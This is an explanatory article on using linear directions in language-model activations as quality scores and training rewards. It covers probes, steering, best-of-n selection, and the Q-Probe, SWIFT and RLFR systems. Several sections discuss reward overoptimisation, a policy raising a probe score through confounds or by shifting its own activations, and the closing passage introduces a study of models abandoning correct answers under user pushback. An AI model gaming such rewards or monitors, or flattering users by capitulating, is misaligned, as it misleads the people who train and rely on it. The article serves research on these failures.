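# Linear directions in model representations as reward and quality signals

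## How a direction in a model's activations becomes a score

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a researcher can turn each list into a single score by using a dot product to measure how far it extends along a chosen direction. Researchers use such scores to estimate whether a statement is true, whether a model is answering honestly, or whether an answer is good. They can also use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or as the reward when training a model. The score is simple to compute, but it is much harder to know what it measures.

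### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. A token's vector after a given layer is its *activation*, or hidden state, at that layer. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) reports that some models have 30 layers or fewer and others have 80 or more, and that a typical activation has several thousand entries. A token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole answer.

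A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds its own output, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For a token with starting vector e and layer outputs o₁, o₂ and so on, the activation after layer l is

hₗ = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₗ

No single entry of this vector is special, because rotating the whole space, and the model's weights with it, would not change what the model does. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may involve thousands of entries at once. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that the vector should also get longer as more layers add to it. Raw scores from different layers are therefore not on the same scale.

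### The linear representation hypothesis

Measuring a property along a direction makes sense only if the model represents the property as a direction. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, as Braun (2025) states it in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, is that models encode some features approximately as directions. The strong form is that they encode all features, or the vast majority, as directions.

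The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is almost certainly false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a recurrent network (an older kind of sequence model) stored a token's position in nested shells.

The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. A model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why. Linear probes, small classifiers that read a single direction, reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white ones. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy on the same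 model rose to 99%, so the result depended on how the feature was defined. "Quality" and "helpfulness" can be defined in many more ways than the colour of a stone.

A useful score requires two conditions that the weak form doesn't guarantee. The property being scored must have a direction at the layer being used, and more of the property must mean a larger value along that direction. Braun lists the second condition separately, as scalability, and a dataset labeled only good or bad barely tests it.

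A probe can also work well on a feature that the model doesn't use. Lee and colleagues separate the *formation* of a representation (whether a linear read-out can recover the feature) from its *use* (whether later computation depends on it). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a different distinction, between storing features as directions and being able to retrieve them linearly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims.

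### Finding the direction

The usual starting point is a set of examples with labels, say good and bad answers. The researcher runs the model on each and records the activations. Let μ₁ be the average activation of the good examples and μ₀ the average of the bad ones. The *difference of means* direction is

d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where ‖·‖ stands for the length of a vector, so that d has length one.

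*Logistic regression* fits a classifier instead. It searches for a weight vector w and an offset b in the formula

p(good | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

and picks the values that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The direction is then d = w / ‖w‖. With either method, the score of a new activation h is its *projection* onto d:

s(h) = d·h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + …

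Any activation is the sum of a part along d and a part perpendicular to d, and the score depends only on the part along d. Activations in Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model Braun studied, have 4,096 dimensions, so the score leaves out 4,095 of them.

The two methods differ in how they treat spread. The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups. A classifier also tilts away from directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot, because that variation blurs the boundary. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two treatments with one formula:

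w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, while a small λ applies the full correction for spread. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression approaches the same corrected direction with enough data.

The choice between the two methods often matters little, but their directions can differ more when the examples are hard to separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between the two directions, where 1 means identical. For compassion it was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate.

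### Correctness and length: a worked example

Suppose activations had only two entries, the first for how correct an answer is and the second for how long it is. Correctness is the *target*, the property the score is supposed to measure. In the fitting data, all the good answers happen to be long, at (1,2), and all the bad ones are short, at (0,0). Length is then a *confound*, a property that varies with the target in the data but is not the target. Real activations have no labelled axes, which makes confounds hard to spot in practice.

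The difference of means is (1,2), which has length √5, so d = (1,2)/√5. Logistic regression finds the same direction because the two groups differ only along (1,2). The score makes no apparent errors on the data used to fit it, but it becomes unreliable on kinds of answers that data didn't include.

| Answer | Activation | Projection | Cosine with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and right | (1,2) | 2.24 | 1.00 |
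| Long and wrong | (0,2) | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| Short and right | (1,0) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Short and wrong | (0,0) | 0 | undefined |

The long wrong answer scores four times as high as the short right one because four fifths of the gap between the two groups was a difference in length, and the direction reproduces that gap. If the researcher had included the two mixed cases with their proper labels, the averages would have been (1,1) for right answers and (0,1) for wrong ones. The direction would then have been (1,0), which measures only correctness.

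### How good is the score?

The standard measure of a probe is its *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting them doesn't change it.

The AUROC is 1 on the worked example's fitting data and 0.75 on the four answers in the table, because the right answer scores higher than the wrong one in three of the four possible pairs there. A reader who saw only the 0.75 could easily take the score for a decent, slightly noisy measure of correctness.

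A score is *calibrated* if it can be read as a probability, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are good. A raw projection is not on a probability scale. Logistic regression produces numbers between 0 and 1, but these can be badly off on data unlike the data it was fitted to, even when they still rank the answers correctly.

A probe can reach a high AUROC with very few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. Adding many negatives (1,750 legitimate emails, or 340 honest answers) raised the AUROC of their best probes by about 0.05 on average compared with a balanced set. Needing so few positives helps when detecting rare misbehaviour, but it also means that a good AUROC doesn't show that the training examples covered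 a wide range of cases.

### Cosine similarity and averaging over tokens

For a unit vector d, the dot product with an activation h is d·h = ‖h‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. An activation can therefore score high because it points close to the direction of d or because it is long. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by ‖h‖, so the score depends only on the angle.

There is a decent argument for ignoring an activation's length when scoring it. Most current models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes most of the information in the length. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens, then swapped their lengths. Swapping directions disturbed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths. They also built sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break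 activations into many candidate features, and replaced the dot product with a score close to the cosine. Averaged over eight tasks, the best single feature's accuracy at recognising a human concept rose from 0.667 to 0.813. The ordinary dot product did better only on sentiment.

Vector length can carry the signal, though. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses how far reasoning models' activations move between tokens and layers to predict whether their answers are correct. Replacing distance with cosine similarity made the predictions much worse on those models, sometimes worse than chance. It is therefore worth testing both scores for each property. In the worked example, the long wrong answer beats the short right one on both scores.

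Cosines in these spaces also tend to be tiny, and a value near zero can mislead readers unless they compare it with the other values. Hazenoot and colleagues scored financial sentences for environmental content with a direction from Qwen-3-14B. The average cosine was −0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.005, yet the scores identified environmental sentences with an AUROC of 0.984.

An answer has many tokens and hence many activations, so something has to combine them. The plainest choice is the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses this form for its baseline linear probe:

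s = (1/T) × (d·h₁ + d·h₂ + … + d·h_T)

for an answer of T tokens. Because the projection is linear, averaging the scores gives exactly the same result as averaging the activations and projecting once. Scoring each token first has the advantage, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) exploits, that a researcher can colour in a text and see which words drove the total. The equivalence fails for cosine similarity, where every token counts equally however long its vector.

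Averaging token scores dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens, such as one false sentence in a long and otherwise accurate answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists common alternatives, including the maximum token score, the last token's score and the highest average over any short window. No rule is best in every case. Hazenoot and colleagues found that the last token worked best on environmental content and a maximum on social and governance content. But when they built ten-sentence paragraphs with a known number of sentences about the concept, the averaged score tracked that number best, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93. This is some evidence for scalability, although the test measured how much of a text is about a topic, not how strongly any one sentence expresses it. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which tests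 probes for a model's uncertainty, found that the average and the last response token were about equally good on familiar data, but the average held up better on unfamiliar data.

### Steering and ablation

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information. To test whether the direction also affects behaviour, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the direction, h → h + a·d, and check whether the model's behaviour shifts towards the property. In *ablation*, they remove the component along the direction, h → h − (d·h)d, and check whether the behaviour weakens or disappears.

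Neither steering nor ablation fixes a confounded direction. In the worked example, steering along d adds two units of length for every unit of correctness. Ablating d moves the long right answer from (1,2) to (0,0), which removes both properties. A change in behaviour would show that something along d affects the model's output, but not which property caused the change.

Steering any model hard enough will change what it writes, so a fair comparison of directions has to hold the general disruption fixed. Sadeghi and Becker measured how far each intervention shifted next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compared directions at equal shift. For truthfulness and sentiment, in three models, the best direction for reading the property was not the best for steering it. The directions that worked better for steering were closer to the difference of means, and this pattern held in 59 of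 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

A theorem in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) suggests why. Suppose one fixed vector v is added to every bad example's activation to bring it as close as possible to its good partner's. The mean difference minimises the average squared distance that remains, just as an average minimises squared error in general. The theorem covers only moving activations, not what the model then writes, but in the paper's multiple-choice tests the mean difference also beat a classifier's direction on all seven behaviours, for example by 90% to 80% on refusal. How well a direction reads a behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well it steers, and vice versa.

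### Reading, selecting and training

People put a finished score to work in three ways, and each asks more of it than the last.

Reading a score from the model's activations doesn't change what the model writes. Someone looks at the score, or an alarm goes off when it crosses a threshold. AUROC and calibration on realistic inputs are the right tests for this use, and probes can do well on them. In all twelve combinations of model and topic that Hazenoot and colleagues tried, the probe classified sentences more accurately than the same model did when asked directly, by 6.1 percentage points on average.

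A developer can use the score to select outputs through *best-of-n*, which means sampling n outputs for the same prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change. For this use, the score needs to rank answers to the same prompt well, especially at the top of the ranking. A probe might have a high AUROC across a whole dataset only because it separates easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. If the candidates are the long wrong answer and the short right one from the table, best-of-2 picks the wrong one every time.

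Reinforcement learning can use the score as the *reward*, the number each output receives during training. The training algorithm adjusts the weights of the model being trained, called the *policy*, so that outputs with high reward become more likely. Over many rounds this pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score, including kinds of output that nobody labelled when fitting the direction. In the worked example, a unit of length adds 0.89 to the score and a unit of correctness adds 0.45. Correctness cannot exceed 1 but length has no limit, so a wrong answer at (0,3) scores 2.68, more than the long right answer used to fit the direction.

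A developer who uses a *frozen probe* in training, one that stays unchanged while the policy trains, must also choose which model's activations it reads. If the probe reads a fixed copy of the original model as that copy processes the policy's text, the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. If it reads the policy's own activations, training can also raise the reward by shifting those activations along d without changing the text.

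## Why a projection might work as a reward, and systems that use one

Training a model to raise a projection relies on a chain of six claims, and the reward is only as good as the weakest of them.

1. The activations carry information about the target.
2. One direction recovers enough of that information to rank outputs.
3. The labels stand for the target.
4. The direction responds to the target and not to a confound.
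5. The reading holds on new inputs.
6. The reading still holds when people select outputs, or train a policy, to raise it.

A high AUROC on held-out examples is good evidence that the activations carry some information and that one direction recovers it. It is much weaker evidence that the direction measures what was intended, because held-out examples usually come from the same source as the fitting data and share its faults. If the graders preferred confident answers to correct ones, a probe that reproduced their grades perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 but would measure confidence. A direction can also measure the wrong thing when the labels are accurate. In the worked example, every label was right, but the direction still mostly measured length.

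Testing a probe on new inputs can expose a confound, since length and correctness may be correlated on one topic but not on another. But researchers choose these test examples without looking at their scores. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning select outputs for high scores, so they also favour errors that raise the score. This failure, called overoptimisation, can occur even with a probe that passed every test on a fixed set of examples.

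### Reasons to expect it to work

The usual alternative is a reward model, a second language model that reads the finished answer and scores it. A projection takes far less computation because the model writing the answer has already computed the activations. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters with probes of 300,000 or fewer, and the probes cut the time and computation per answer by orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller if the probe reads activations from a fixed copy of the model, since the copy has to process the text as well.

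A probe can also learn from little data. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) fitted linear probes on the activations of Code-LLaMA-7B to predict which of its programs would pass their tests. A probe trained on only 50 programming problems, choosing among 48 candidate programs, reached a pass rate of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for a single random sample. Labels were easy to get because test cases could mark as many sampled programs as the researchers wanted. On human preferences, where a person has to make each label, the linear probe stopped improving after about 20% of the 200,336 comparisons.

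A small probe has little capacity to overfit. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argue that a large reward model can fit limited data in many ways, some of which fail on new inputs or under training, and that a small probe on existing features has fewer ways to go wrong. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this, as their results got worse when they replaced the linear probe with small networks of two or three layers. But a probe with 4,096 weights and an offset can usually fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples perfectly, so on a small dataset much of the protection against overfitting comes from the penalty on large weights. A probe also needs no spare capacity to learn a confound, and the one in the worked example did so with two weights.

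One reason a projection might work as a reward is that a model's activations may contain information missing from its written answers. Li and colleagues prompted Code-LLaMA-7B to judge its own programs and kept the best of 48. The pass rate was 0.31, barely above that of a random sample. Their best probe on the same model's activations reached 0.46. The comparison was uneven because the probe was trained on labelled programs and the prompting method was not, but the information the probe used must have been in the activations.

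*Features as Rewards*, a web post by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work, offers three possible explanations for why a model would leave such information unused. The model may not be confident that the task calls for true statements, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent but made-up statements because checking facts was too expensive. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may connect poorly to the parts that produce the text. Goodfire presents all three as guesses.

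### Ordinary reward models already end in a projection

Using a projection as a reward is less exotic than it sounds. To build an ordinary reward model, a developer takes a pretrained language model, removes the final layer that predicts the next token, and puts a linear layer with a single output in its place. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

where h is the last layer's activation, usually at the final token. The developer then collects pairs of answers in which people preferred y₁ to y₀, and minimises

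−log σ(w·h(x, y₁) − w·h(x, y₀)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The offset b cancels out. What remains is a projection, apart from the length of w.

Training an ordinary reward model adjusts w and the network that computes h together, so if no direction separates good answers from bad ones at the start, training can change the activations until one does. A probe on a frozen network can only use the directions that earlier training left there. Both are vulnerable to bad labels and confounds.

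In one small-data comparison, probes on a frozen network selected working programs more often than a trained reward model did. Li and colleagues built the reward model by putting a linear head on Code-LLaMA-7B and training the network beneath it with LoRA, a method that learns small add-on matrices instead of updating every weight. When this reward model chose among 48 programs, the pass rate was 0.34. Probes on the frozen network reached between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on how the researchers fitted them. There were only 464 training problems, which probably hurt the reward model more because it had more parameters to train. The probes also read an intermediate layer while the reward model read the last one, so the choice of layer may explain part of the gap. The result is a poor guide to how general reward models perform, since developers train those on hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

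### Directions taken from a sentence

A reward direction can be found without labelled examples. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to place matching images and captions close together in a shared space. The LAION aesthetics predictor is a linear model fitted to predict human ratings from CLIP's image vectors. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) takes the direction from a sentence instead of from ratings.

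They wanted a simulated humanoid robot to learn poses such as kneeling. Let g be CLIP's vector for the goal, "a humanoid robot kneeling", and s its vector for the current camera image, both scaled to length one. The simplest reward is the cosine similarity s·g. But s also reflects the background, the lighting and everything else in the picture. So Rocamonde and colleagues added a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", with unit vector b, and treated the line from b to g as the change that matters. Their Definition 1, which they call goal-baseline regularisation, is

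R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the line through b and g, and α is a number from 0 to 1. To see what α does, split s − g into a part of length t along the line and a perpendicular part p. The formula then becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ (t² + (1 − α)² ‖p‖²)

With α = 0, the reward is the ordinary cosine similarity. A larger α discounts everything perpendicular to the line, and with α = 1 the reward depends on the image only through one projection. Unlike a raw projection, this reward peaks at the goal and falls off on both sides, so the policy gains nothing by overshooting. Rocamonde and colleagues couldn't be sure that the line captured everything relevant, so they treated α as a setting to tune. Most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

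The robot learned five of the eight poses with a 100% success rate, according to one human rater. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time, and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. But all eight runs used α = 0, so they are evidence for cosine similarity to a sentence, not for the projection. There is less evidence for the projection. On the kneeling task, values of α above zero brought the reward closer to human labels of which images showed the goal. In MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to climb a hill, the reward rose smoothly towards the summit only with both the projection and more realistic textures.

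The quality of the underlying representation mattered a great deal. The robot always learned to kneel with the largest public CLIP model and never did with three smaller ones. With the simulator's original colours and camera angle, even the largest model succeeded only 36% of the time. More realistic textures raised that to 91%, and a better camera angle brought it to 100%. A direction that works on photographs may not work on cartoonish renderings, so the premise about new inputs can fail.

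Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use a simpler contrast. Their score rises with similarity to the goal sentence and falls with similarity to the episode's first image, s₀:

Φ(s) = 0.7 (s·g) − 0.3 (s·s₀)

where all three vectors have length one. This equals s·(0.7g − 0.3s₀), so it is a projection onto a direction (up to scale) that changes with each starting image. To test it, Zhang and colleagues took 24 frames from six successful robot episodes and checked whether the score rose as the task advanced. It rose in 13 of 18 steps, and in all six comparisons of the first frame with the last. The best method based on written captions managed 12 of 18 steps, which is hardly different, but took about two seconds per frame where CLIP took five milliseconds. The score did worst on fine work. In a peg-insertion task the peg was about seven pixels wide in CLIP's input.

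They then built a reward from this score, with a bonus that grows as the task nears completion, and added it to a hand-written reward for training a four-legged robot to walk to a target. Training was faster and smoother than with the hand-written reward alone. Supplementing a hand-written reward is easier than replacing it, because the hand-written part can correct the policy where the projection is wrong.

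### Choosing among answers with a linear probe

In both CLIP systems, a separate network scored the policy's behaviour. Q-Probe instead uses a language model's own activations to choose among its answers, without training the model. The model p₀ generates k answers to a prompt x, and a linear probe computes a value Q(x, a) for each answer a from the activation for the prompt and answer together. The system then samples one answer with probability proportional to e^(Q(x, a)/β).

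The number β sets how strictly the choice follows the score. In the worked example, the long wrong answer scored 1.34 more than the short right one. It would be about 4 times as likely to be chosen with β = 1, and about 670,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the procedure becomes best-of-n.

Li and colleagues proved what happens as the number of candidates grows. The probability of giving answer a approaches

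π*(a|x) = p₀(a|x) · e^(Q(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of e^(Q/β) over the model's answers, which makes the probabilities sum to one. This limit is also the policy that maximises

E[Q] − β·KL(π ‖ p₀)

where E[Q] is the average score under π, and KL measures how far π has moved from the original model. The reason is short. Substituting the formula for π* shows that, for any policy π, the objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π is π*.

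Reinforcement learning often uses this same objective, a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Selection and training therefore favour similar answers, and a flaw in the probe that would spoil one can spoil the other. Selecting from k candidates can make an answer at most k times as likely as it was before, because the answer must first appear among the k draws, whereas training has no such limit.

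The Probe's training loss made a large difference. A probe trained to predict each program's test result by squared error reached a pass rate of 0.38, the same as Code-LLaMA-7B achieves by always taking the most likely next token. A classifier trained on the same results reached 0.40. The best probe reached 0.46, using a loss that estimates the pass rate of the selection procedure by comparing several programs for the same problem. Much of what the other two probes learned was how to separate easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help selection. They also did slightly worse as the number of candidates grew, while the best probe kept improving.

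The best probe also worked on a second set of programming problems, HumanEval, where it raised the pass rate from 0.24 to 0.34. On the original benchmark, a perfect selector would have reached 0.76, so one direction recovered about a third of the possible gain over a random sample. Linear probes gave similar results for human preferences. A LLaMA-7B model's answers beat a reference answer 37.9% of the time, according to GPT-4, and selecting answers with a linear probe raised the win rate to 50.1%. That was higher than the 45.0% from DPO, a popular way of training directly on preferences, and close to the 51.5% from KTO, a related method. A perfect selector would have reached 91.6%.

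Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to reasoning, with a probe they call SWIFT (ELHSR in an earlier version). They first checked that the information was there. Averaging Llama-3.1-8B's activations over each solution to a maths problem, they could tell right solutions from wrong ones with about 80% accuracy at every layer, using only linear methods. SWIFT itself joins the activations from all layers into one long vector hₜ for each token t, and computes two numbers from it:

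rₜ = w·hₜ + b, gₜ = σ(v·hₜ + c)

SWIFT uses one direction to compute each token's reward, rₜ, and another to compute its weight, gₜ, which is between 0 and 1. The solution's score is the weighted average of the rewards, the sum of gₜrₜ divided by the sum of gₜ. Guo and colleagues fitted SWIFT separately for each dataset and model, on 6,000 questions with eight solutions each.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B on five of their six datasets. The first column is for a single sample, and the others are for an answer chosen from 64 samples. Skywork is a general reward model with 8 billion parameters. Eurus is a reward model with 7 billion parameters that Guo and colleagues trained further on their own data.

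| Dataset | One sample | Skywork | Eurus, further trained | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.4 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 90.6 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 53.6 | 79.2 | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Code comprehension | 47.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 83.2 |

The comparison with Skywork favours SWIFT, which was trained on the same datasets and model it was tested on. Eurus is a fairer comparison, and SWIFT clearly beat it on four of the five datasets. A version of SWIFT that used only four of the 33 sets of activations averaged 74.5% on the three maths datasets, against 74.6% for the full version. Because the probe is specialised to one model, every new model needs its own. These results are good evidence that a nearly linear probe can rank a model's answers on familiar kinds of problem, but they provide no evidence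 about unfamiliar kinds.

### RLFR: training a model on its own features

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, using probe scores as rewards. Their method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), is meant to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent but false claims. It rewards the model for correcting or withdrawing claims in its answer that a probe flags.

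The training data began with about 21,000 questions from Longfact++, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma wrote four answers to each. The grader, Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out every checkable claim and looked it up on the web. It checked each claim twice and kept the label only if the two verdicts agreed. Of nearly five million claims, 65.5% were supported, 22.9% were unsupported, and 11.6% were undecided.

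Next, Prasad and colleagues showed Gemma each unsupported claim and asked it to maintain, correct or retract it. Gemma maintained 39.5% of the claims. It tried to correct 47.7%, but Gemini judged only 14.7% of those corrections successful. Gemma retracted the remaining 12.8%, and its retractions were more successful than its corrections, with 69.4% of them good.

Four probes were trained to predict the grader's verdicts from Gemma's activations. A localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. The other two grade the model's response, one for corrections and one for retractions.

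RLFR's four probes all use more than one direction. The localisation probe is a small transformer with four layers, and the other three are attention probes with several heads. Each head weights the tokens by their projection onto one direction, then projects the weighted tokens onto another. The correction probe has 32 heads and sorts responses into five outcomes. SWIFT closely resembles an attention probe with a single head, because it has one direction for weighting tokens and one for reading them. RLFR therefore tests whether activations can supply a reward, but not whether one direction would be enough.

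It also lacks the advantage of needing few labels, since the correction probe was trained on 489,260 graded corrections and the retraction probe on 138,498 graded retractions.

In each round of training, the policy answers a batch of questions. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answers, and the first two probes read the copy's activations and flag claims with at least a 0.7 probability of being false. The policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The frozen copy then processes these responses, and the correction or retraction probe scores them from the copy's activations. Training makes the better-scoring responses more likely and penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a reference model.

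The probe score is only part of the reward. The frozen Gemma also acts as a judge, reading each response as text and answering a few simple questions about it.

- An illegible, badly formatted or overlong response gets −0.2.
- A response gets 0 if it is vague, if it mentions the correction exercise, or if it doesn't take the action it announced. Standing by the claim also gets 0.
- Otherwise the reward is the probe's probability of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.
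- Retractions get at most about 0.62, and corrections that fail a stricter test of specificity at most 0.65.

Because retractions are easier, the policy could learn to retract everything, so another term lowers the reward for retractions when they exceed 40% of responses. These rules block several easy ways to score well on the probe, such as vague apologies. The results therefore reflect both the probes and the rules.

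After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model on held-out questions. That figure includes the effect of choosing the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. The reduction has three parts, each measured as the number of unsupported claims per answer, averaged over three runs.

| Condition | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
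|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained policy, corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same, after counting repaired claims and false alarms | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the 10 points reflect a change in what the model writes unaided. That change is a side effect, because the reward scored the responses to flagged claims, not the original claims.

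The 35 points come from the model making fewer false claims after a correction appears in its own text, perhaps because it no longer builds on the earlier mistake, or because the correction puts it in a more careful mode. Much of this reduction doesn't require reinforcement learning. Goodfire reports that the original Gemma gets a reduction of about 25 points in the same way if the probes flag its claims and it responds as it writes. Counting repairs as well, its total reduction is about 31%.

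The last 13 points come from claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted, minus the harm done by false alarms. The original Gemma stood by between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, while the trained policy stood by none of them. The reward encouraged this, since standing by a claim never earned anything. As a result, the trained model needlessly corrects or retracts about one true claim per answer.

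The probes were better than Gemma's own ratings at selecting responses that resolved hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each flagged claim from the untrained model. Choosing among them with the probes resolved 34% of the hallucinations the system had caught, while choosing by Gemma's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, resolved 22%. As with Code-LLaMA-7B, the probes had been trained on labels and the judge had not. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's own ratings hallucinated more.

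As a tougher comparison, Prasad and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train Gemma directly on the labeled data behind the two reward probes. In a single run, the full system with this model cut hallucinations by 39.4%, but the model on its own produced no fewer. Reinforcement learning with the probes therefore reduced hallucinations considerably more using the same data.

Scoring the first 300 steps with the probes also cost only about $3,800 in computing, whereas Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about $344,000. This comparison excludes the cost of the labels. At the same rate per search, grading the roughly 660,000 corrections and retractions would add about $23,000 to the probes' cost, and checking the original claims would add more, but the probes would still cost far less.

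The policy's gains don't seem to come from making fewer claims. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original model, and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken correction derailed the rest of the answer.

The weakest premise is that the labels represent the target. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results using the same instructions, so a systematic error in its judgments would pass into the probes and then into the policy, and the evaluation would miss it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of its verdicts by hand, which guards against gross errors but is a small sample of several million.

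The evidence that probes still work after training is encouraging but limited. The reward probes chose equally well after training whether they were applied to the policy's activations or the frozen copy's. Goodfire concludes that the policy could change its behaviour more easily than its representations. But the reward always came from the frozen copy, so the policy would have gained no reward by changing its own activations. Researchers disagree about whether a probe would work as well if the reward came from the policy's own activations.

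## Directions that are real but weak

The first two premises are that a model's activations carry information about the target, and that one direction recovers enough of it to rank outputs. Most of the evidence for them comes from tests of whether a direction predicts a label better than chance. A direction can pass such a test and still predict the label too poorly to be useful. Even if it predicts the label well, the model may never use it.

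### Significance and size

Suppose the scores of good and bad answers follow two normal curves with the same spread, and let d′ be the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. If we draw one good and one bad answer at random, the difference between their scores is also normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The chance that the good answer scores higher is therefore

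AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d′ = 0.2, the AUROC is 0.556.

With 2,000 examples of each class, the standard error of d′ is about √(1/2000 + 1/2000) = 0.032, so a d′ of 0.2 is about six standard errors from zero, and chance alone would almost never produce it. Yet the score puts only 56% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing. Testing on more examples would make the 56% estimate more precise but would not raise it. At this sample size, even an AUROC of 0.52 would be statistically significant.

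The same weakness limits best-of-n. If score and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an answer scoring z standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality ρz standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 16 random scores is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 therefore improves quality by 1.77 standard deviations if the score tracks quality perfectly, but by only 0.35 if the correlation is 0.2, which corresponds to ranking about 56% of pairs correctly. The gain grows slowly with more candidates. Best-of-100 with the weak score gains 0.50, less than the 0.56 gained by choosing between two answers with a perfect score.

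A small gain may still be worthwhile if the score takes almost no compute. But with a correlation of 0.2, quality accounts for only 4% of the variance in the score, and the calculation treats the other 96% as harmless noise. If much of that 96% comes from answer length, best-of-16 will pick much longer answers that are only slightly better.

### A direction for giving in to pushback

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested for significance, size and use in one study. A model capitulates when it answers a question correctly, the user objects, and it switches to a wrong answer. This switch is called a *flip*, and a right answer that the model keeps is a *hold*. The study tested eight models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on questions from a pool of 568 trivia questions. The user objected with plain doubt, an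 appeal to authority, distress, or other people's opinions, each in five wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the replies.

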